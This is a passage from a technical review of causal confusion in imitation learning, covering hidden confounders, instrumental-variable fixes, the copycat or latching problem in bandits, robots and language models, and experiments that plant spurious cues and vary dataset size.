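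To get past this limit, a learner needs information that the graph doesn't express. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) studies one kind, the knowledge that an arrow disappears in certain circumstances. In the paper's example, the recordings omit the speed limit, which affects both the driver's speed and the outcome. In heavy traffic, the driver's speed no longer depends on the limit, so a clone can match the driver there.

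The whole task is imitable only if the graph for every circumstance passes the ordinary test. The speed-limit example fails in light traffic, so a carmaker could trust this clone only in heavy traffic. Jamshidi and colleagues show that passing in every circumstance is also sufficient under an additional assumption about the graph's structure. Deciding whether a task is imitable is NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently, whereas the ordinary single-action criterion needs only one quick check.

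### Noise that lasts for more than one step

The hidden variable can be something the expert doesn't know either. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022), a pilot tries to fly a quadcopter in a straight line through a persistent wind. The recorder stores the heading the craft actually took, which is the pilot's intended heading plus the push of the wind. A wind that has already blown the craft left keeps pushing it left. Being too far left therefore correlates with moving further left in the recordings, and a clone can learn this pattern as if the pilot had intended it.

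Swamy and colleagues write the recorded action as

a_t = π_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t−1}

where s_t is the state at step t, π_E is the expert's policy and each u is a random gust that affects two consecutive actions. The previous action also contained u_{t−1} and helped to produce the current state, so this gust is a hidden common cause of s_t and a_t.

In an invented example, let s be the distance from the intended line, and let each recorded action a be the change in s over one step. The pilot always tries to correct half the distance, so π_E(s) = −0.5s, and the gusts are independent with variance 1. Over a long recording, s² averages 4 and s times a averages −1. Cloning by least squares divides −1 by 4 and gets −0.25, so the clone corrects only a quarter of the distance. In the same wind, its typical distance from the line is about 41 per cent larger than the pilot's. With a longer recording,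 least squares would only estimate the same wrong value more precisely.

An instrumental variable, or instrument, removes this bias. It influences the input, is independent of the hidden cause, and affects the output only through the input. The previous state, s_{t−1}, meets all three conditions because it helps determine the current state, it precedes the gust u_{t−1}, and the pilot reacts only to the current state.

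The learner can therefore use only the part of the current state that the previous state predicts, which doesn't contain that gust. In the example, the average of s_{t−1} times a_t is −1.5, and the average of s_{t−1} times s_t is 3. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.5, the pilot's true correction. A larger sample brings this estimate closer to the true value.

For nonlinear policies, Swamy and colleagues offer two algorithms. DoubIL first trains an ordinary clone, then uses a simulator to redraw each state from the one before it, and then trains a second policy to predict the recorded action from the redrawn state. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains a second network to predict the policy's errors from the previous state and adjusts the policy until the network can no longer predict them. On two simulated walking robots, both algorithms nearly matched the expert given enough data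 and clearly beat cloning.

Comparing either result with an ordinary clone also tests for confounding, because the gap between the two policies in a given state equals the average noise there. The team, two of whom also worked on the paper by Spencer and colleagues, repeats that paper's point that the experiments of de Haan and colleagues contain no real confounder. They suggest that correlated noise may cause some of the failures others have seen on large datasets.

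The method assumes that the noise adds to the action and dies out after a known number of steps. If it lasts longer, the learner has to use an earlier state as the instrument, and earlier states predict the current state less well. In the quadcopter example, the state one step back has a correlation of 0.75 with the current state, and the state two steps back has a correlation of 0.375. A weaker instrument needs more data and gives a looser guarantee.

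Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, combine this kind of noise with information only the expert has. In their example, an airline's pricing staff know about seasonal patterns that the dataset omits, and fluctuating costs unknown to the staff also affect the recorded prices. Shao and colleagues use the history up to some number of steps ago as the instrument, and aim to predict the expert's choice as well as the full history allows. They point out that unless the noise is assumed to be additive, the recordings can only bound the causal effect.

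### Compass and wind in larger mazes

Most tests of the graphical methods used short tasks with few variables. Tagor and colleagues tried the methods on simulated robots walking through mazes for up to 2,000 steps. In the ant mazes, wind pushes a legged robot around and deflects its compass. The expert knows the robot's true orientation, while the learner gets only the compass reading. In the humanoid mazes, ground tremors replace the wind and a vibration sensor replaces the compass.

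On tasks this long, the exact sequential criterion is slow to apply and produces a list of inputs that keeps growing. Tagor and colleagues assume that the causal structure is the same at every step and that hidden influences reach back only a fixed number of steps. They solve the problem once on a short stretch, then use the same pattern of inputs at every step, as a sliding window. They prove that these inputs satisfy the exact criterion if the assumptions hold. Solving the short stretch takes seconds, while solving all 2,000 steps takes about four hours.

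They ran four learning methods with and without this adjustment. Unlike cloning, the other three also practise in the environment. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the expert's, while SQIL and IQ-Learn estimate the long-term value of each action. The causal versions ignore the compass or vibration sensor. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best non-causal method |
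|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The ant results are very clear, but the results for the largest humanoid maze are inconclusive, because the expert itself rarely succeeds there and the differences are within the margin of error. Causal cloning also falls further behind the expert as the mazes get longer, because choosing the right inputs doesn't fix covariate shift.

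The zeros come from runs in which the wind behaved differently than in the demonstrations. Under the original wind, the causal and non-causal versions of GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn earned similar returns, so testing there wouldn't have revealed the problem. The harm also depends on how badly the wind disturbs the compass. At 15 per cent of the full disturbance, non-causal GAIL solved the medium ant maze 80.5 per cent of the time, slightly more than causal GAIL at 76.6 per cent, because a slightly unreliable compass is still useful and causal GAIL ignores it. At half the full disturbance, non-causal GAIL's success rate fell to 40.0 per cent, and the rates for SQIL and IQ-Learn fell to zero.

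The theory doesn't fully cover these mazes either, because the learner isn't given the true orientation. The conditions for perfect imitation therefore fail, and the adjusted policies can only approximate the expert.

### Where the causal graph would come from

The main objection to the graphical methods is that somebody has to supply the graph. Kumor and colleagues call this "a fundamental requirement" for any learner that faces hidden variables, and Tagor and colleagues warn that a single missing arrow can lead to the wrong choice of inputs. The researchers knew the graph for the mazes because they had built them.

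More recordings can't replace that knowledge. As with the brake lamp, an expert who did read the compass could have produced the same frequencies at the junction. In that case the learner should use the compass, because the wind would affect the expert's choices through it. Two graphs therefore fit the recordings equally well but differ on whether the learner should use the compass.

Some methods learn a causal graph from demonstrations. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) does this for a robot's observations and actions, but it assumes that the random influences on different variables are independent. That assumption rules out hidden common causes, so the method suits problems like the original brake lamp better than ones like the compass.

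Using instruments replaces the need for a full causal graph with assumptions about the noise. The learner still has to know part of the graph, namely that the expert doesn't react directly to the earlier state.

The most likely source is the people who build and operate the system, and they may not need to know very much. For the junction, they need to know only that the expert never saw the compass and that the wind disturbs the compass. An engineer could probably establish both facts from the wiring and the sensor's data sheet. This is much harder for a policy that works from camera images, because nobody has a short list of variables to connect in a causal diagram.

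An experiment can also supply a missing fact. If someone turned the compass at random during a few demonstrations and the expert's choices stayed the same, that would rule out the compass as a direct cause of the expert's actions.

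## Why a policy that reads its own past actions may repeat them

If a hidden fact stays the same throughout a task, the learner may be able to work it out along the way. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of drivers who have heard a forecast of ice and slow down even where they can't see any. A car trained to imitate these drivers doesn't get the forecast, but a record of how its tyres have gripped so far could partly replace it, so it seems sensible to give the policy its history as an extra input.

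But the history also contains the car's own speed. In the recordings, fast driving is good evidence of a dry road, because the drivers knew the forecast. When the clone drives, its speed only reflects what it did a moment ago. If the clone still infers a dry road from its speed, it keeps driving fast because it has been driving fast. Researchers call this latching, or the copycat problem, and have often seen it in driving policies.

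### Five arms and a hidden right answer

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a five-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly pulls one of five arms on a machine. The same arm is right throughout the game, and the expert knows which one it is and usually pulls it. After each pull, the machine gives positive or negative feedback, which is sometimes wrong. The learner sees the pulls and the feedback but not the identity of the right arm, which is called the context.

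Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues analyse this game in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), with adjustable error rates for the expert and the feedback. Suppose the expert pulls each of the four wrong arms 2.5 per cent of the time, for a total error rate of 10 per cent, and the feedback is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

Let c be the context, a_i the i-th pull and o_i the feedback on it. When the expert plays, each round contributes two probabilities that depend on c, one for the pull and one for the feedback. By Bayes' rule, somebody who watches the expert should believe in context c in proportion to

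p_off(c | history) ∝ p(c) · ∏ π_E(a_i | c) · p(o_i | a_i, c)

When the learner plays, its pulls depend only on the history. The probability of each pull is then the same for every c, so it cancels when we scale the beliefs to add up to 1. That leaves

p_on(c | history) ∝ p(c) · ∏ p(o_i | a_i, c)

The two beliefs differ by one factor, π_E(a_i | c), the expert's probability of making that pull if c is the right arm. Leaving it out amounts to conditioning on do(a_i) rather than on a_i. Off-policy imitation learns only from the expert's recordings, in which the expert made every pull, so it keeps the factor. A clone then applies the same factor in games where it made the pulls itself, and so treats its own choices as evidence of what the expert knew.

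Suppose the first pull is arm 3 and the feedback is negative. The table starts from 1,000 games that open with arm 3, played either by the expert or by a learner that picks its first arm at random.

| Who plays | Failed pulls where arm 3 is right | Failed pulls where arm 3 is wrong | Chance that arm 3 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 900 × 0.2 = 180 | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 69% |
| Learner | 200 × 0.2 = 40 | 800 × 0.8 = 640 | 6% |

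In its own games, the clone uses the 69 per cent figure after one failure on arm 3, but the correct figure is 6 per cent. Each further failure multiplies the clone's odds for arm 3 against any other given arm by (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.025 × 0.8) = 9, so its belief in arm 3 rises to 95 per cent after two failures and 99.5 per cent after three. Under the on-policy formula, each failure divides the same odds by 4, so the belief falls to 1.5 per cent after two failures and 0.4 per cent after three.

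### Why more recordings leave the belief at 69 per cent

The figure of 69 per cent is exactly right for the expert's games, and a million more games would only confirm it. Any policy that acted on a different figure would have a higher loss on held-out recordings. As with the faulty hazard sensor, the policy with the lowest loss fails in use. Ortega and colleagues state that the bias remains however much data the learner has and however flexible its model is.

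Vuorio and colleagues tested this by generating new expert games for every training update, so that the clone never ran short of data. As in the original paper, the expert was right 60 per cent of the time and the feedback was wrong 25 per cent of the time. The clone was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one pull to the next. It came very close to the policy that the off-policy formula implies, both on the expert's games and on its own. On its own games, that policy chose the right arm much less often than the expert did.

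### When feedback outweighs the learner's own pulls

Latching isn't inevitable. Swamy and colleagues simulated learners that apply the two formulas exactly for many combinations of the two error rates, and checked them after 2,000 pulls. The on-policy learner matched the expert unless the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert for some combinations and failed badly for others, with a sharp boundary between them. In one failing case, it picked an arm at random and repeated it indefinitely, so it was right in one game in five.

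The boundary is sharp because it depends on whether a failure raises or lowers the clone's odds on an arm. In the formulas, pulling an arm multiplies those odds by 0.9 / 0.025 = 36, whatever the feedback. Negative feedback then multiplies them by the ratio of wrong to correct feedback, which is 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4 in the example, so the net effect of a failure is the factor of 9. If the feedback were wrong less than once in 37 pulls, a failure would lower the odds, and the clone would eventually abandon a wrong arm. Above that rate, each failure strengthens the clone's belief in the arm. The same threshold holds over a long game, even though the clone occasionally tries other arms, as the expert does.

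A less reliable expert changes this threshold. If the expert errs 40 per cent of the time, a pull multiplies the odds by only 6, and the clone tolerates feedback that is wrong up to once in seven pulls. The expert in Ortega's game errs that often, but the feedback is wrong once in four pulls, so a clone can still latch onto a wrong arm. Ortega and colleagues show three sample games for each formula. The learner settled on a wrong arm in two of the off-policy games and ended up mostly on the right arm in all three on-policy games.

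Swamy and colleagues explain the benefit of expert mistakes in terms of coverage. Mistakes lower C, the ratio of learner to expert visits in Spencer's bound. An expert who errs 40 per cent of the time pulls a given wrong arm five times in a row about a thousand times as often as one who errs 10 per cent of the time. The recordings then contain many more of the histories that a struggling learner encounters. This more varied data helps where more of the same would not, though the clone is also copying a worse player. If the expert never errs, a clone puts all its probability on its first arm after one pull, and unreliable feedback can't change that.

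### Training on the learner's own games

On-policy imitation trains on histories that the learner produced, and in DAgger the expert labels them. In the table, a first pull of arm 3 failed in 680 learner games, and the expert would choose arm 3 next in 52 of them, or 8 per cent. In the 260 expert games where the same thing happened, the expert chose arm 3 next in 164, or 63 per cent. Ordinary supervised learning gives a good policy when trained on the expert's labels for the learner's games, but a latching one when trained on the expert's own games.

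Ortega and colleagues point out that this goes beyond DAgger's original purpose of covering situations missing from the recordings. When the context is hidden, the clone needs the expert's new labels even if it predicts the recordings perfectly. If DAgger served only its original purpose, its advantage would shrink as the clone's predictions improved and disappear once they were exact.

The learner still has to guess at the start, so it can't match the expert on every pull. Swamy and colleagues therefore compare average reward per step over a very long run, where early mistakes have little effect. They call a task asymptotically realizable if, given enough history, some available policy can act as the expert would. They prove that in such tasks an on-policy learner's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most Hε. ε measures how much the learner's choices still differ from the expert's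 late in the learner's own runs, and H is the reward lost to one mistake if the expert then takes over, much like u in Spencer's bound. If ε falls to zero and H is finite, the learner's average reward matches the expert's.

The learner must therefore be able to identify the context from the history and recover from its mistakes. The bandit meets both conditions as long as the feedback is informative and the learner keeps trying every arm, because a wrong pull wastes only one round. The motorway drivers in the previous section fail the first condition if the tail light changes from moment to moment, because earlier observations are then little help in inferring its current state. The impossibility results still hold for such cases.

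For a clone, the corresponding bound adds up the errors from the whole run, including the early ones. Swamy and colleagues show why this can matter, using the example of a learner that walks along a cliff and slips off with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. At step 999, the chance of a slip is only 1 in 1,000, but the learner has survived that far in only 1 run in 1,000. The example shows that an error rate can approach zero too slowly to keep the learner from falling. It doesn't favour on-policy learning, though, because no policy can recover from the fall.

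### Simulated runners with and without a memory

Swamy and colleagues also tried two simulated robots. The first, HalfCheetah, had to run at a target speed that changed between episodes. The expert saw the target, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. The second, Ant, a four-legged robot, had a target speed that the learner saw only after 200 steps. Some learners received only the current state, and others also received the four previous states and actions.

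Adding the history lowered the clone's average reward on both robots, even though the history contained information about the hidden target. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and given enough steps, it predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it.

This fits the theory but doesn't isolate the cause. The clones learned from only 25 demonstrations, while DAgger got the same 25 plus nine rounds of new, labelled runs. Too little data could explain part of why the clones did worse, since a longer input takes more data to fit. Vuorio and colleagues ruled out that explanation in runs with unlimited expert data on three tasks: a similar HalfCheetah task, one where a four-legged robot had to find a hidden goal, and one with a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls were sometimes swapped. On all three, a clone with a memory did much worse than the same kind of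 network trained with the hidden variable as an input.

### Inferring the context from the environment's responses

Asking the expert for new labels is expensive, and sometimes the expert is no longer available. Vuorio and colleagues replace the expert's answers with practice in the environment. The learner first acts alone, and an inference network learns to summarise each run in a hidden variable that helps predict how the environment responds to actions. Because the learner has no access to the true context, its actions contain no extra information about it. The network therefore has to infer the context from the environment's responses, and the result is called the on-policy belief.

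The trained network then assigns a value of the hidden variable to each of the expert's recordings, and a policy learns to copy the expert given the current state and that value. When deployed, the learner alternates between updating its estimate of the hidden variable and acting on that estimate.

In the bandit, this method came very close to the ideal on-policy policy. On the three control tasks it clearly beat cloning, and it matched DAgger on two and came close on the third. Swamy's theory also gives a guarantee for methods like GAIL, the classifier-based method from the maze experiments, but that guarantee seems hard to obtain in practice. GAIL beat cloning only on the lunar lander and did worse than cloning on the other two tasks.

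Vuorio and colleagues also show that a learner can sometimes calculate the on-policy belief from the recordings alone, without playing any games. Suppose each demonstration in the bandit with the careful expert lasts 1,000 pulls. The expert pulls the right arm about 900 times and each wrong arm about 25 times, so the learner can identify the context of that game from the most frequent arm. It can then use the feedback on the other arms to work out how often a wrong arm gives a positive signal, and calculate the belief from these figures.

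The general theorem assumes infinitely many recordings of infinite length, a context that never changes within a recording, and an expert who repeatedly tries every action in every state. These are strong assumptions, but the result qualifies the claim by Swamy and colleagues that interaction is necessary to prevent latching. The recordings contain enough information to identify the right policy, even though cloning doesn't find it. To find it, the learner has to know which entries in the recording are actions and that one hidden fact applies throughout each game. Ortega and colleagues had left learning from recordings alone as an open problem and said it would require assumptions about the hidden variable rather than a larger dataset.

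The method fails when the expert never makes a mistake. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* gives a construction that we can picture with a coin, two buttons and a screen. The expert sees the coin and always presses the matching button. The screen shows the button pressed in one environment and the coin in the other.

The two environments produce identical recordings, and both buttons appear in them. But if somebody presses the first button without looking at the coin, the screen shows that button every time in one environment and half the time in the other. This construction, published in 2026, shows that the learner needs to see each action under each value of the hidden variable, not just somewhere in the data.

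### Language models that read their own output

Language models first learn to predict text written by people, who often knew things that don't appear on the page. When a model generates text, its own words become part of its input. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model treats the name in its input as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper. It then repeats the guess with more confidence than it had at first.

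One experiment tested the mechanism on a small model and a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed at random. The experts in the training data always knew the full code, so the lock always opened after the right number of flips. The model learned to predict that it would open after its own flips too. Retraining the model on its own games reduced the KL divergence between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate at opening the lock rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. The retraining corrected what the model predicted about its guesses, but couldn't reveal the five random settings.

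The evidence from larger models is less direct. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma2 models bandit histories in which one action appeared many times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, even when its reward was low, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14 per cent of the time. Schmied and colleagues connect this to the copycat problem. But a larger model should fit the off-policy belief more closely, and here the larger model repeated the action less, so the small model may simply have been copying a pattern.

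Another of their experiments agrees better with the theory. They fine-tuned a model on 32,000 games played by UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, and the clone performed about as well as UCB. UCB chooses its pulls from the history alone, which the clone also had, so its past pulls carried no hidden information for the clone to misread.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They asked models to keep a running sum over many turns and replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with over 200 billion parameters. One possible explanation is that the errors are evidence of a careless author, and the model continues the transcript as that author would. However, the models could see all the numbers they needed for the sum,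 so this isn't a pure case of the hidden-context problem.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their developers trained them with reinforcement learning, and Douglas and colleagues would expect such training on a model's own outputs to help in this way. But these models also drop their earlier reasoning from the history, and Sinha and colleagues leave open whether the training or the dropped reasoning kept them accurate.

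An agent can repeat its actions without latching. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models earned more reward after being trained to play bandits, but more often abandoned the best arm for good. These agents gave too much weight to a few early rewards. A latching clone instead gives so much weight to its own past pulls that later feedback can't correct its choices.

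## Experiments that plant a spurious cue and vary the number of demonstrations

A policy that keeps repeating its last action may be latching, but it may also have had too few demonstrations or too small a network. To separate these explanations, researchers can plant a spurious cue, an input that predicts the expert's action without causing it, and compare a policy trained with the cue to one trained without it. If nothing else differs, the cue must have caused any gap in performance. Researchers can then repeat the comparison with larger datasets to see whether more demonstrations from the same source close the gap.

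### Five tasks with the previous action added

De Haan and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of this kind in 2019. They used MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and recorded its behavior.

The learner's input came in two versions. The confounded version included the expert's previous action, either as extra state variables or, in the games, as a small symbol drawn on the screen. The original version replaced the previous action with random noise for MountainCar and Hopper and left the game images unchanged. Both versions used identical networks and the same demonstrations, and every policy reached near-zero error on held-out expert recordings.

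The noise keeps the number of inputs equal, so a longer input can't by itself explain a gap. The control for the games is less clean because those policies received two consecutive frames, and in Pong the paddle's movement between frames already reveals much of the last action. The original version therefore contained a weaker form of the same cue, so the comparison may understate the harm.

### Reward against sample size

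With the original inputs, the policy's reward approached the expert's as the dataset grew. With the previous action added, the policy needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward in some tasks, and in others it didn't reach it at any dataset size tested.

The cue only slowed learning in the cases where the gap closed, as Spencer's group would expect. When the gap stayed open, we can't tell from the curve whether ten times as many demonstrations would have closed it. In MountainCar, the position and speed determine the expert's action, so in theory the gap should eventually close.

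That could take a long time because, as with the brake lamp, copying the previous action gives the wrong answer only in frames where the expert changes its action. An expert gets out of the valley in about 100 steps. If it changes the direction of its push three times, 25 recorded runs contain only 75 such frames out of 2,500.

The result was clearest in Pong, where the policy that saw the previous action had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than the one that didn't, but earned less reward when it played. Overfitting can't explain this, because overfitting would have raised the held-out loss.

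These comparisons show that the cue did harm in these tasks, but they can't show how often recordings contain such cues, because the researchers added this one. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they did so deliberately, to make evaluation easier. The planted cue is also unusually easy to use because it gives the previous action exactly, in a fixed place, whereas a policy that works from ordinary camera images would have to infer that action.

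### Twenty-seven Atari games and a scoreboard

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the test to 27 Atari games. The previous action was drawn in the corner of the image, and the learner saw only a single frame, so it couldn't also infer that action from movement between frames. The researchers compared plain cloning with their own method, OREO, which hides randomly chosen objects in the image during training so that the policy can't depend on any one of them.

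On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, plain cloning averaged 3.2 and OREO 14.2. On Enduro, they averaged 241 and 523. To compare results across all 27 games, scores were scaled so that random play is 0 per cent and a human player is 100 per cent. Cloning averaged 73.2 per cent and OREO 105.6 per cent. The medians were much closer, at 44.1 and 51.2 per cent, so a few games probably account for much of the difference in averages. Plain cloning scored higher in some games, including Breakout.

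On eight of the games, the researchers also varied the number of demonstrations, using 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50. OREO stayed ahead of plain cloning throughout this tenfold increase. But its advantage is an imperfect measure of the harm done by the planted digit, because OREO also outperformed the other methods on unmodified games. De Haan's sweep isolates the effect of the cue better because it compared plain cloning with and without the digit.

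The same work also gives evidence that the score shown in Pong, a standard benchmark, is a harmful cue even though nobody planted it. The researchers trained one policy on normal screens and another on screens with the score masked, then tested each on both kinds. The policy trained without the score played well on both, and the policy trained with it played poorly on both.

### Measuring how much a clone copies

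A policy can copy the previous action without receiving it as an input. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) used six simulated robots and hid all velocities and external forces from the policy, which received only the current and previous joint positions. Two successive positions reveal how fast each joint is moving, which the policy needs to know, but they also reveal roughly what the expert just did.

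To measure copying, Wen and colleagues trained two small networks, one on the expert's runs and one on the clone's, to predict each action from the nine before it. If the clone copies more than the expert, its actions should be easier to predict. The second column below shows how many times larger the prediction error was for the expert than for the clone.

| Robot | Expert's error relative to the clone's | Clone's reward | Expert's reward |
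|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 39 | 565 | 4,963 |
| Ant | about 10 | 1,750 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 8 | 293 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 592 | 2,428 |
| Reacher | 5 | −64 | −10 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 820 | 1,336 |

The clone was more predictable than the expert on every robot. Wen and colleagues also report that greater predictability went with lower reward, but the pattern is rather loose: Ant had the second-highest ratio and still earned three-quarters of the expert's reward. The causation could also run the other way. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving, and a motionless robot's actions are easy to predict whatever keeps it still.

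Wen and colleagues took a more direct measurement inside the network on Hopper. They tried to recover the previous action from the clone's internal features and the current action, and the error was about 13 times smaller than with the current action alone. So the clone had kept much more information about the previous action than it needed to choose the current one, though this doesn't prove that it used all of that information.

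The extra frame still raised the average reward on five of the six robots, taking HalfCheetah from −38 to 820. On Humanoid, the reward fell slightly, by less than the variation between runs. But the fit improved far more than the behaviour did. On Walker2d, the second frame cut the held-out error by two-thirds, yet the clone earned less than a quarter of the expert's reward.

Wen and colleagues used one dataset size per robot, from 1,000 recorded steps for the simplest to 200,000 for Humanoid, so they did not test the effect of more data. Vuorio and colleagues provide better evidence on that point because they ran experiments with unlimited expert data, and the clones with a memory still did badly.

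### Why plain cloning did well on standard benchmarks

The MountainCar and walking-robot results from Spencer and colleagues belong to a larger set of benchmark tests, which show little sign of any of this. These are the average scores with 25 expert trajectories per task, with higher being better:

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone that also sees the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
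| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

Adding the previous action did not make the clone collapse on any task. It made almost no difference on the first five tasks, and lowered the average score by 13 per cent on Ant and 17 per cent on Walker2d. The scores varied so much that these drops, especially the one on Ant, are weak evidence of a real effect.

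Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaker results of earlier work to weaker optimisation and less suitable networks. They trained their robot policies for 20 million steps. De Haan's near-zero validation errors don't rule out this explanation, because a policy that mostly copies already has a small error, and long training could still improve the policy's predictions in the few frames where copying fails.

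The two sets of experiments also overlap less than the dispute suggests, since MountainCar is the only task on which both groups report results with the previous action added. Spencer and colleagues tested a plain clone on Hopper, where it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554, but their table of results with the added action omits Hopper. They ran no Atari games, so their results don't contradict the finding on Pong. Their control also had no noise input, so the small losses on Ant and Walker2d could come from the longer input alone.

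Standard benchmarks differ from Wen's experiments mainly in giving the learner velocities as well as positions. The learner can therefore reproduce the expert, which puts these tasks in Spencer's easy regime. Spencer and colleagues conclude from cloning's good scores that these benchmarks are too easy, not that cloning is safe, and they call for harder ones.

They ran no experiments with hidden variables themselves, but they point to a variant in Wen's results that limits how much information passes from the observations to the action. They say it earns rewards similar to DAgger's in many of the tasks. That is fair for DAgger with 100 expert answers, which earned 701 on Walker2d against the variant's 962, but DAgger earned 2,170 with 1,000 answers. The variant also differs from plain cloning because it penalises the policy for using information.

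The results are compatible. When the learner sees all the relevant information, a few dozen demonstrations and long training can be enough to overcome a planted cue, at least in simple tasks. Neither Spencer's results nor Wen's are evidence that this also holds when the learner is missing information.

### Predicting fifty actions instead of ten

The experiments of 2019 to 2021 are now mainly out of date as a guide to how well cloning performs. They used fairly small networks, each trained on a single task to output one action at a time. Current robot policies are much larger and usually predict many future actions at once.

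*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of predicting actions in chunks. In one simulated task, a robot arm enters a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions change every episode, so it has to remember how many it has already pressed. The researchers trained policies on past camera images to predict either 10 or 50 actions at a time, then trained a classifier to predict the number of pressed buttons from each policy's internal features.

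The classifier read the count correctly from both policies' features on the expert's recordings. On the policies' own runs, its error rose 7.2-fold for the 10-action policy and 2.9-fold for the 50-action one. The 10-action policy also succeeded much less often. A policy that received the count directly did about equally well with either chunk length, so short chunks weren't a handicap by themselves.

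A plausible explanation is that the last action predicts the next one very well but is a poor guide to what the expert will do 50 steps later. If so, longer chunks would weaken the spurious correlation without changing the recordings. This fits the finding that a policy trained to predict 50 actions at a time still did better than the 10-action policy when it executed only the first 10 of each chunk before predicting again.

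Sobol Mark and colleagues also tried to teach the 50-action policy the count by adding a penalty for miscounting during training. Counting accuracy improved on held-out expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs it fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and the success rate fell from 56 to 19 per cent. They conclude that the data covered too few of the histories that an imperfect policy produces. More near-perfect demonstrations would add few such histories.

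### Varying the correlation instead of the sample size

Researchers still use de Haan's basic design. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025), for instance, adds icons that depend on the expert's action to images from a driving simulator, with 20 expert trajectories on each of 10 routes. But that test compares training methods on a fixed dataset, and experiments that vary how strongly the cue correlates with the expert's action are more informative about whether more demonstrations help.

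Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, planted a link between the camera's viewpoint and the robot's task. Their simulated dataset had two parts, each with its own set of object positions and its own range of viewpoints. They tested each policy with these pairings swapped, so that a policy that relied on the viewpoint would reach for the wrong place.

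They measure the planted link by the information that viewpoint and task share, scaled so that 1 means each determines the other. If the two parts have no viewpoints or tasks in common, and the two vary independently within each part, the link is

I = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within both parts, in bits. With one viewpoint and one task in each part, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each part, C is 8 and the link falls to one-third. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the formula, so recording each combination a thousand more times leaves the link as it was.

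The experiments broadly agreed with the formula. When Xing and colleagues widened the range of viewpoints within each part or moved the two ranges closer together, the policies went from never succeeding on the swapped combinations to succeeding some of the time. The policies began to master the task only after their reliance on the viewpoint had faded.

In another test, the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. This made the dataset more varied, but it also meant that the viewpoint identified the task exactly. One model's success on swapped combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

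Xing and colleagues repeated the basic experiment on a real robot arm with π₀, a model that other researchers had already trained on large robot datasets. After further training on two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint, the model succeeded on 20 per cent of the swapped tests. When they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75 per cent and the model no longer chose its task by the viewpoint.

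Adding the third object also made the dataset larger, so this comparison doesn't separate variety from quantity. In another run, the researchers added variety without collecting new demonstrations by using an image generator to redraw the existing recordings from the other viewpoint, and success rose to 55 per cent.

Adding the third object surprisingly improved the policy, even though none of the new recordings showed either of the first two objects from the other viewpoint. The tested combinations were still missing from the data, so the data didn't rule out a policy that used the viewpoint for those two objects. Training happened to produce a better policy, presumably because a single rule that ignored the viewpoint now fitted all three objects.

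### When a larger dataset does slightly worse

Without a control, reward that fails to rise with more demonstrations is weak evidence of a spurious cue. Park and Levine found that more data can lower performance even without a planted cue. On one simulated task with a block, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly but significantly worse than those trained on 10,000. On a task with several objects, policies trained on 30,000 demonstrations did worse than those trained on 10,000.

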